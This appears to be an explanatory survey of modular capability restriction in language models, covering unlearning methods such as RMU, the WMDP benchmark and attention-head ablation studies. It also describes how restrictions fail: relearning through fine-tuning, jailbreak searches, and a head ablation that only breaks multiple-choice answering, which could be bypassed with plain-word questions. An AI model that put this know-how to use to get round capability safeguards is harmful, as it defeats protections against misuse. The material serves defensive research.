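# Designed and emergent modularity as means of restricting what language models can do

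## Modules in language models and what reliable restriction requires

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It learns whatever subjects the text covers, including some that its developer would rather not make available to every user. Most safeguards operate outside the network and screen questions and answers. Modular restriction changes the network itself. The developer tries to confine one capability, such as advanced virology, to a part that can be switched off or deleted without affecting the rest of the model. Any part that can be removed as a unit counts as a module. Researchers have either searched trained models for parts that became specialised during ordinary training, or deliberately built removable parts and trained the model to concentrate the capability in them.

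Reliable restriction is needed because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and bad ends. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which describes how the company handled the problem in its model Claude Fable 5. At launch, Fable 5 was blocked from answering almost all biology questions. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect safeguarded topics, sent these questions to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology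 research or drug development.

Better classifiers cannot fully solve this problem, because the wording of a question often does not determine whether a model should answer it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same query may be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why, and proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly divides biology prompts into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer. Companies have begun to base access on who the user is. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announces three tiers of access for security professionals, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends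 GPT-Rosalind access to vetted developers and US government partners.

Users with different levels of access can still be using the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the generally available Fable 5.1 and the trusted-access Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone who gets past the public version's safeguards reaches the capability behind them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) raises this objection to refusal training, output filters and classifiers in general, because they restrict the model's output but leave the capability in the model. External safeguards are even less secure on open-weight models, because users can download the weights and remove the safeguards, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) notes.

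A cleaner arrangement would use two versions of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one with the capability, for users who have passed a review, and one without it for everybody else. It also warns that removing the capability from the only deployed model could make that model useless to legitimate researchers. Roland and colleagues call the set of capabilities in a served version its *capability profile*. Modules are attractive because they might let a developer serve many profiles from a single set of weights. Whether they can depends on what the parts of a network are and what happens when one is removed.

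### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to them.

A layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between token positions through parallel units called attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, then adds the result to the token's running vector. A pronoun's vector can thus gain information about the noun it stands for. The feed-forward half, often called the MLP, processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate values are its neurons.

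Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models split the feed-forward half into many blocks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A small learned function called the router makes the choice. As Jin and colleagues set it out, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix with one row per expert, which yields one score for each expert. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and outputs

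y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over those K experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the gate weights gᵢ(x), which come from the scores, add up to one.

Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and a token gives them scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Experts 1 and 2 process the token, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 (the exponential of each score, divided by the sum of the two exponentials). If the developer deletes expert 1, expert 3 takes its place, and the weights become about 0.62 for expert 2 and 0.38 for expert 3.

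Ablation means switching a module off or deleting it, and the example shows that this is not quite the same operation for every module. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablate an attention head by setting its output to the zero vector, so nothing takes its place. A deleted expert usually has a substitute, so if performance barely falls, the expert may have been unimportant or the substitute may have been good.

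Developers can also add modules to a finished model. The most common kind is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while the base model stays frozen. These weights are usually thin "low-rank" matrices (LoRA).

### Filtering, unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted material out of the training data. It is the usual standard of comparison for methods that remove capabilities. Roland and colleagues call separately trained, filtered models a gold standard for access control, because a model that never saw the material contains little for an attacker to extract. However, every capability profile needs its own training run, so a developer who wants to grant or withhold four subjects independently has to train 2⁴ = 16 models. Filtering also needs accurate labels, because a virology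 paper that the filter misses stays in the training data.

Unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. Methods of this kind typically use two collections of text: a *forget set*, which stands for what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which stands for what it should keep. For hazardous knowledge the usual reference method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It works on the model's internal states and not on its answers. Let h(t) be the original model's internal state on a text t at some chosen layer, and h′(t) the state of the model under revision. RMU adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

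‖h′(f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h′(r) − h(r)‖²

Here f is a passage from the forget set, r is a passage from the retain set, u is a random direction, c is the size of the push in that direction, and α is the weight on the second term. The first term pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text towards a meaningless target. The second term keeps the states on ordinary text where they were.

One version of the WMDP paper calls the method CUT and computes the direction of the push by taking the model's internal state on the prompt "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic and subtracting its state on the corresponding prompt for an expert. In that version, Li and colleagues found that updating three consecutive layers was enough, which leaves the weights of all other layers unchanged. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and related methods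 for pushing on internal states indiscriminately, even though wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap there.

Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure the result. It has about four thousand multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. Instead of asking for weapon recipes, the question writers tested precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and they removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for serious misuse, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could enable such misuse, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into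 a working plan. Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it with specialist papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

### Boundaries and contents

The word "modular" runs together two questions about a part of a network: who drew its boundary, and who decided what it holds.

The model's architect sets the boundaries of attention heads and ordinary experts. Each head and each expert has its own block of weights before training starts, and a developer can later remove one without editing the rest. Nobody decides in advance what each one will learn. Ordinary training adjusts all these weights together to predict text better, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether a given expert has learned chemistry, punctuation or a bit of everything. Heads and ordinary experts thus have designed boundaries and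 emergent contents. With GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, developers design both by adding blocks of neurons and using labels on the training data to control which block learns which subject.

Sometimes a module's boundary is also partly discovered. Bair and colleagues, for example, identified five attention heads on which a model's mathematical ability depends. The architect defined each head, but it took a search to identify these five as a group.

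In *designed modularity*, training decides in advance which module a given capability goes into. *Emergent modularity* is specialisation that arises in ordinary training. Whether a module can be removed cleanly is a separate question from what it contains. A removable expert may hold only a small share of the model's knowledge of virology, along with much of its French. Even with designed modularity, training can put virology into the block reserved for it and still leave some of it in the weights that all subjects share.

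### Necessary, sufficient, absent

Suppose a researcher ablates a few attention heads and the model stops answering virology questions. This shows that the heads were necessary for the task, at least as tested, but not that they stored the knowledge. A head might only copy the name of a virus from the question to the position where the model computes the answer. Without the copy, the facts stored in the feed-forward layers don't affect the answer, but they remain in the model, and a little further training might teach another head to do the copying.

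Bair and colleagues describe their task-specific heads as "necessary, but not sufficient". In preliminary experiments, they kept those heads and knocked out most of the others, and the model did quite poorly, so the task must also need processing elsewhere in the network. They also distinguish their work from unlearning, since they damage performance to find out where it comes from and do not claim to remove knowledge reliably.

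Sufficiency is a different finding. Hardly any part of a language model is sufficient for a task by itself, since even a block that stores virology knowledge needs the layers that process English. But a researcher can show that switching the part on, with the rest of the model in place, brings the capability up to full strength. A provider needs this for its authorised users, but it doesn't show what the model can do with the part switched off. For example, a virology adapter may well raise the scores of a model already trained on the virology literature, but removing the adapter leaves the model with what it had learned from that literature.

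Restriction requires that the rest of the model lack the capability once the module is removed. Only evidence of this would let a developer release the remaining model to the public with confidence, and it is the hardest to establish. A model may fail to answer because it lacks the knowledge, because it refuses, or because the ablation damaged something else it needs to produce the answer. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to recover the correct choices from unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which is better evidence that the knowledge is gone than a low test score. But this result covers only what a simple classifier can find in the model as it stands, and a user with the weights can change them.

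### Five tests

Jin and colleagues set three requirements for a removal method. It should remove the hazardous capability as thoroughly as possible with minimal damage to the rest of the model, let the developer keep serving the full capability to authorised users, and produce a public version that stays safe under later fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Splitting the first requirement in two and adding Bair and colleagues' practice of checking on more than one dataset gives five tests, which apply to removed heads as well as to purpose-built modules.

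*Depth* is how close the restricted model comes to a model that was never trained on the subject. The usual reference point is a data-filtered model, trained with the subject's material removed. This model can still score above chance, because grammar and general biology carry over to a subject like virology. Roland and colleagues suggest that in small models, most of the progress on any specialist domain comes from general language structure. If the filtered model scores 35% on a four-choice test, a restricted model that also scores 35% may have lost everything it could lose. Filtered models are expensive to train, so researchers who don't have one use chance (25%) as a cruder reference point.

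*Selectivity* is how well the model's other abilities survive. An overall average is a weak test of it. With CUT, Li and colleagues reduced the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam across academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, however, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless material closest to what the method was meant to remove. Neighbouring subjects should therefore be scored separately. Some of the damage there may be unavoidable because, as Roland and colleagues concede, it may be impossible for any method to separate two capabilities that overlap heavily.

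*Persistence* is whether the removal survives fine-tuning. The return of a removed capability under such training is called relearning. Resistance to clever prompts is a weaker property because fine-tuning, unlike prompting, alters the weights. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on two sample questions. The search broke the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but drew only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, without any attack, then raised its WMDP-Bio score from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

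Roland and colleagues instead fine-tune on about half a million tokens of the removed subject and record the best result the model reaches. Their figures are not comparable with those from the other procedure, which uses a large amount of ordinary training rather than a small amount on the removed subject. No method can guarantee that a capability will never return, because even a filtered model can learn virology from enough virology text. The useful measure is how much data and computing it takes to restore the capability, compared with teaching it to a filtered model from the same starting point.

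*Generality* is whether the loss holds across question formats and datasets. Bair and colleagues score mathematics on two datasets, GSM8K and Arithmetic, and program-writing on two others, and expect the heads that matter for a capability to matter on both of its datasets. Checking generality is especially important for multiple-choice tests. In WMDP, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable, so a model that had only lost the ability to match answers to letters would score about 25% even if it still knew virology. Li and colleagues also tested on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, and accuracy was similar to that on the public set both before and after unlearning. This supports generality across questions but provides little evidence of generality across formats, because the withheld questions were also multiple-choice.

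*Restorability* is whether authorised users can regain the capability. A developer who uses unlearning can provide this by keeping the original model. Li and colleagues propose giving everyday users the unlearned version and approved users, such as virology researchers, the unrestricted original. The developer then has to store and run a separate full model for each profile, whereas a module could be switched on for one user and off for the next. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to remove the module before publication and keep it secure, since anyone who obtained it could combine it with the public weights to restore the capability.

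## Removing five attention heads that a task depends on

Attention heads are an obvious place to look for emergent modules, since anyone with the model's weights can switch them off one at a time. Bair and colleagues studied how much of an ability a model loses when only five heads are removed. They tested six open models, three Llama and three Qwen, with between 512 and 1,920 heads each. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five of the 1,024 heads cut the model's score on school mathematics problems by about half, while its average on four general tests fell by only one point.

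### How the search works

The straightforward way to find such heads is greedy search. The researcher removes one head, measures accuracy on the task, puts the head back, and does the same for every other head. The researcher then selects the head whose removal lowers accuracy most and repeats the sweep without that head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so finding five this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. One-shot greedy search takes only 1,024 because it makes a single sweep and selects the five heads whose removal lowers accuracy most.

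Bair and colleagues need far fewer evaluations because they remove many heads at once and work out afterwards which removals hurt performance. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

Suppose a model has eight heads and scores 80% on some task. Only head 6 matters for the task, though nobody knows this yet, and removing it lowers the score to 40%. Run 1 removes heads 5, 6, 7 and 8, run 2 removes heads 3, 4, 7 and 8, and run 3 removes heads 2, 4, 6 and 8. The scores are 40%, 80% and 40%. Head 6 is the only head removed in runs 1 and 3 but kept in run 2, so a 40-point effect of head 6 explains all three scores. Testing each head separately would have taken eight runs. Other explanations also fit the scores. For example, heads 2 and 5 could each be worth 40 points, but that explanation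 needs two heads instead of one and a total effect of 80 points instead of 40.

A regression makes this choice when there are a thousand heads. Let M be the number of runs and y the list of accuracies. The table Φ has one row per run and one column per head, with a 1 where the run removed that head and a 0 where it did not. The method then looks for the list of effects x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

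(1/2M) · ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the estimated change in accuracy from removing head j, β₀ is the estimated accuracy with every head in place, and λ is the weight on the second term. The first term measures how badly the estimates reproduce the observed accuracies. The second adds up the sizes of all the effects, so it favours solutions in which most effects are exactly zero. This is called a Lasso regression. The method then removes the five heads with the most negative effects.

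For mathematics on Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues made 100 runs on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each run removed about 2% of the heads, or about 20, because removing many more would impair the model so badly that the contribution of any one head would be hidden. They compared choosing heads at random with a balanced ("stratified") choice that removes every head about equally often. The balanced version was more stable, and across four tasks on this model it used 100 or 200 evaluations, compared with 100 to 400 for the random version.

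In one comparison on GSM8K, removing the five heads found by the balanced search lowered the score by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for one-shot greedy search and 55.4 for full greedy search. On all four tasks, removing the heads found by full greedy search lowered the score more than removing those found by the balanced search. The difference was clearest on rhyming, where the score fell by 59.3 points with full greedy search and 34.5 with the balanced search.

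The evaluation counts also exclude tuning. Bair and colleagues try several numbers of runs and several removal rates, then keep the combination that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Trying all nine combinations of their suggested starting values takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot greedy search needs on this model. The method therefore saves the most evaluations for someone who already knows good settings or has a model with many more heads.

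### Two assumptions

The method assumes *sparsity*, meaning that only a few heads matter much for a given task. It also assumes *additivity*, meaning that removing several heads lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Bair and colleagues treat departures from additivity as noise, without claiming that it holds for all heads, and cite their results as evidence that the approximation is good enough.

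In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested what the approximation leaves out, using a method that also estimates the joint effects of combinations of heads. They pruned heads from Llama 3.1 8B while trying to keep its accuracy on history questions high, and their choices beat those of a Lasso in early, middle and late layers. Joint effects between heads in the same layer grew markedly in the deeper layers. In reply, Bair and colleagues ran both methods on GSM8K. Removing the heads their own method found lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 points for ProxySPEX, and the searches took 300 and 500 evaluations respectively. The comparison was not quite even, because ProxySPEX was given a tenth of its original number of evaluations and searched only three layers, though these included the two most important mathematics heads.

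Additivity thus seems adequate for finding some of the heads that a task depends on, but much less adequate for finding all of them. If two heads can each substitute for the other, removing either one alone changes nothing, and only removing both reveals that they matter. If each run removes 2% of the heads, a particular pair is removed together in about one run in 2,500, so a search of 100 runs tests only about 4% of all pairs. That gap may be acceptable to someone who wants to understand the model, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to restrict it, because an undetected pair can preserve the capability.

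### How much ability remains

The main results are drops in percentage points, which are hard to interpret without the starting scores. The table below gives the drops and starting scores for GSM8K and for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The scores after removal are averages over three searches.

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | Share lost | MBPP, before → after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
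| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 69% | 32.2 → 25.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 62% | 46.2 → 35.8 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 52% | 58.4 → 46.7 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 50% | 53.6 → 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 73% | 37.6 → 2.7 | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 51% | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100% |

These are large effects for so few heads. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B, its GSM8K score fell by about 6 points and its MBPP score by about 1. The large effects also don't depend on replacing the heads' outputs with zero, a somewhat artificial choice. Replacing each head's output with its average lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for zero.

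Most of these results, however, show only partial removal. GSM8K answers are numbers, with no options to guess from, so a model with no mathematical ability would score close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B still solves more than a third of the problems, and it keeps four-fifths of its programming score. Searching with 300 evaluations instead of 100 increased the average drop in GSM8K score from 40.6 to 52.4 points. Only the Qwen models came close to losing a capability completely, and only in programming.

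The results look better on selectivity. Removing the mathematics heads lowered the general average by 0.2 to 1.3 points. This average combines MMLU with HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC Challenge (school science). Removing the programming heads of Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its general average by 3.7 points, but its HellaSwag score fell by 9 points, from 80.4% to 71.3%. Removing that model's rhyming heads had a similar effect on HellaSwag. One head is on both the model's mathematics list and its rhyming list, so the heads that the search finds are only loosely "task-specific".

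The evidence that the effects generalize to other tests of the same capability is strong for the larger Llama models and weak for the others. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, from 85.3% to 25.1%. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered its GSM8K score by 37.2 points, and removing the programming heads lowered its score on HumanEval, a second programming test, by about 16 points. On Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, removing the GSM8K heads only lowered the Arithmetic score from 51.7% to 49.7%, so whatever those heads contribute to word problems isn't calculation. For the Qwen models, Bair and colleagues give results on one dataset per capability, so no second test confirms the near-total loss of programming ability.

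### What the mathematics heads do

Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the loss on GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B. L16H21 is head 21 in layer 16, with both numbers counted from zero. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found both heads in a 2024 study of arithmetic. In a sum such as 23 + 58, L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second.

If these heads only supply the numbers, removing them removes the calculation's inputs but leaves whatever performs the calculation intact. That would fit Bair and colleagues' description of the heads as necessary but not sufficient.

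Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, suggest that tasks involve many more heads in the same model family. They gave every head an adjustable gate that could pass all, part or none of its output, and trained the gates so that the model predicted a task's text as well as possible. They trained them once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to drop them. A head whose gate stays open under pressure to close presumably helps with the task. By this measure, 52.6% of heads helped with mathematics, about twice the share for syntax or common-sense questions.

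Nam and colleagues also found that different small sets of heads could be enough for the same task, and that one head could help or hinder depending on which others were active. They describe this as low modularity. This is consistent with the five-head result, because a process can have a few bottlenecks and still draw on half the network. It may also explain why the model keeps so much of its mathematical ability when the bottlenecks are removed.

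### Universal heads and unstable lists

The search sometimes returns heads that nearly everything depends on. Bair and colleagues call them *universal heads* and filter them out before reporting results for a task. This is reasonable, but it means part of the selectivity comes from the researchers rather than the search.

In the Llama models, the universal heads are in the first two layers. Removing just one head, L1H29, from Llama 3.1 8B has the most drastic effect. The model then scores zero on Arithmetic, MBPP and HumanEval, and about 1% on GSM8K. On word problems it often repeats a single sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP it writes a function that checks whether a number is prime, regardless of what the problem asks for, and on HumanEval it prints repeated backticks.

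The model stops working when attention head L1H29 is removed. Its score on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test, falls from 72.5% to 25.1%, which is chance level. Judged by that score alone, the hazardous knowledge would count as completely removed.

The heads lower on each list are less dependable than those at the top. Bair and colleagues compared their GSM8K heads with the five from one-shot greedy search. Their method recovered a third of those five on average with 100 evaluations, and just over half with 300. They explain that only two heads matter much, and the others have small effects that are hard to rank. In their published lists, all four search methods find L16H21 and L15H13 for GSM8K, but they agree on only one head for MBPP. A developer who removed five heads based on one search would probably remove one or two that matter and several that the search selected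 by chance.

### Whether larger models localise more

Bair and colleagues conclude that capabilities are more localised in larger models, perhaps because a larger network can have more specialised heads. If so, removing heads should become more useful as models grow. Their figures only partly support this conclusion.

Removing five heads lowers the Llama models' GSM8K scores by 22.8 points at 1B, 40.8 at 3B and 40.6 at 8B. But the 1B model scored only 32.9% to begin with, and as a share of the original score, the loss shrinks with size, from 69% to 62% to 52%. The Qwen models lose 31.7 points at 3B, 60.5 at 7B and 23.3 at 14B, with no steady trend. The 14B result is hard to interpret because that model starts at 45.8%, well below the smaller Qwen models, and something other than weak mathematics may have been holding its score down. On rhyming, dependence on five heads decreases with size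 in the Llama models and increases with size in the Qwen models.

The claim has some support, because five heads are 1% of the heads in the smallest Llama model but only 0.25% of those in Qwen 2.5 14B. An equal drop in performance in a larger model therefore comes from removing a smaller fraction of its heads. However, Nam and colleagues found almost the same distribution of helpful and irrelevant heads in Llama models from 1B to 8B.

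An experiment on a simpler ability suggests the opposite. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the five heads that most visibly perform induction eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of its benefit, depending on the model. The two lowest figures came from GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, two of the larger models, where other heads evidently compensated. The experimenters chose the heads by what they attend to, not by how much damage removing them causes, so the comparison with Bair and colleagues is indirect. Still, these results give developers no reason to assume that a larger model will concentrate a capability in a few heads.

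### The hazardous-knowledge test

Mathematics and rhyming are convenient to study, but there is no need to restrict models' ability to do them. The WMDP result bears most directly on restriction, and it is negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads found for each subject lowered the score from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues also tried their greedy searches, but no method produced a large drop.

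The few heads that turned up were not very specific. L31H14, in the last layer, appears on lists for biology and cybersecurity and on two of the lists for Arithmetic. It probably has more to do with how the model gives answers than with biology or cybersecurity.

This failure could be expected, because Bair and colleagues study capabilities that do not rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation, whereas WMDP largely tests facts. Heads move information between positions, and five of them are unlikely to contain everything a model knows about a subject. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) offers related evidence from text that models have memorised word for word. Pruning heads reduced how much of this text the models reproduced, but pruning different sets of heads had this effect, and random pruning sometimes reduced it more than targeted pruning did. The paper concludes that memorisation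 is distributed across the attention mechanism.

The smaller models at first seem to tell a happier story. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the single head L0H14 brought all three WMDP subjects down to chance:

| Test | Before | After removing L0H14 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 |
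| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 |

Removing the head also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, to chance, which we would not expect if the head stored hazardous biology. MMLU and WMDP share a multiple-choice format, in which the model answers each question by choosing one of four letters. A second head in the 3B model and one in Llama 3.2 1B behaved the same way. Bair and colleagues call them "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and suggest that they handle the question format rather than the subject matter.

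Research on how models answer such questions makes this reading more plausible. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates knowing the answer from *symbol binding*, which is matching the answer to its letter. It isolates symbol binding with a trivial task, in which the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks for the colour of corn and lists four lettered colours. Every model tested could name the colour when asked directly, but some did badly when they had to give the letter. In the models that could give the letter, a small number of attention heads raised the probability of the correct one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had described similar "correct letter" heads in the model Chinchilla.

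*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found the same two steps in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Simple classifiers could identify the winning option from the model's internal states as soon as it had processed the last option. They could identify that option's letter only later, shortly before the model answered. A model can therefore select the right option and still fail to give its letter.

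None of this research identifies L0H14 itself. The letter heads that Wiegreffe and colleagues found are in the middle and later layers, while L0H14 is in the first layer, too early for the model to have worked out an answer. L0H14 may prepare something that the later heads need, such as a record of which letter belongs to which option. It is also a poor candidate for storing virology knowledge, because it is so early in the network.

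ARC Challenge is also a multiple-choice test, yet performance on it survived, probably because of how it was scored. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) describes two ways to score such tests. An evaluator can show the model all the options and ask for a letter, or withhold the list and measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer separately. Only the first method requires letters. Bair and colleagues don't say which they used for ARC Challenge, but their Llama 3.1 8B's starting score of 55.2% suggests the second. Borchmann measured the comparable Mistral 7B at 54.1% with separate scoring and 74.6% with the options shown.

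Removing L1H31, one of the universal heads, from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 32.8 points on ARC Challenge and 47.8 on HellaSwag, but by only 0.2 on MMLU and not at all on WMDP-Bio. The two pairs of tests evidently depend on different mechanisms. If the model did answer ARC Challenge questions without using letters, then the 3B model without L0H14 could still retrieve science facts.

Asking the altered 3B model the WMDP questions without answer options would settle whether it had lost only the ability to handle the multiple-choice format. Bair and colleagues report no such test, so the case for this explanation is strong but circumstantial. Nam and colleagues ran a comparable check on the same model with harmless word tasks. They searched for gates that would stop the model following a written instruction but leave it able to learn the task from examples. On turning singular nouns into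 plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to zero when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92% when it gave examples. The model could still form plurals even though the gates stopped it from following the instruction to do so.

Removing L0H14 lowers WMDP accuracy to chance in all three subjects and barely affects mathematics, programming and text completion. Without the MMLU score, a developer could mistake this failed restriction for clean removal of hazardous knowledge. If the format explanation is right, a user could get around the restriction by asking the question in plain words.

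### Persistence and restoration

Bair and colleagues report no fine-tuning after removing heads, so it is unknown how quickly the lost performance would return. Performance on mathematics might return quickly, since further training may only have to teach other heads to deliver the numbers, but this is an untested guess.

Restoring the capability for an authorised user is easy by comparison, because the provider only has to switch the heads back on.

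### When removing a head helps

Not every head contributes to every task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal makes a model *better* at a task, rather than heads the task depends on. In each of three models with about three billion parameters, they removed every head one at a time and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all pairs and triples among those ten, chose the best set, and measured the effect of removing it on questions they hadn't used to choose it.

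Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on Arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5% without further training. Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.3 points on Arithmetic and 5.2 on MBPP. Other gains were small enough that chance may have contributed. SmolLM3's improvement on MBPP, for example, was 8 more correct programs out of 500.

Nguyen and colleagues model mathematically how successful training could leave a harmful head in place. A tiny attention network with three heads learns two tasks and receives a signal U in both. Task A requires the network to ignore U, and task B requires it to multiply U by a number a. The network can't distinguish the two tasks, so it has to use one multiplier for both. The best compromise is a/2, which leaves each task with a squared error of a²/4.

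The proof then shows that if the weights start small and random, training concentrates the response to each signal almost entirely in one of the three heads, chosen at random. Each task also has one useful signal that causes no conflict. The head that handles U has a (2/3)² = 4/9 chance of handling neither of these. In that case, deleting it lowers the error on task A to about zero and raises the error on task B from a²/4 to about a². With a = 2, the error on task A falls from 1 to about 0 while the error on task B rises from 1 to about 4, so the total error rises from 2 to about 4.

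Nguyen and colleagues state that they haven't shown that this mechanism causes the gains in real language models. Their results table gives accuracy only on the task for which they chose each set of heads, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on other tasks fell. The theory implies that removing heads to restrict a model may damage one capability but strengthen another. Bair and colleagues saw something similar when they removed L0H14 from Llama 3.2 3B. The model's output of swear words on their twelve test prompts rose by about 40%.

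In this theory, whether a head can be deleted cleanly also depends on chance. In the other five of the nine cases, the head that handles U also carries a signal that one of the tasks needs. A developer who reserves a head for one subject before training does not have to rely on chance.

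## Whether locating a capability shows where to remove it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a single fact appeared to be stored in a model gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Their experiments tested a version of the assumption that a capability should be removed from the parts a model seems to need for it. Researchers who study localised unlearning have been arguing about the result since.

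### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Causal tracing, a method that Hase and colleagues took from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, locates a fact by damaging a prompt and then partly repairing it. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but at one point in the network replaces the internal state with the state from the undamaged run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored state carried information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

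effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.6, for example, the effect would be 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. Hase and colleagues restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

For their edits, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to one matrix in a single feed-forward layer so that the model completes the prompt with a chosen false answer. ROME is usually applied to layer 6 of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, because tracing effects averaged over many facts pointed to the early and middle layers. To check whether tracing also worked for individual facts, the researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each one at nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible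 rise.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

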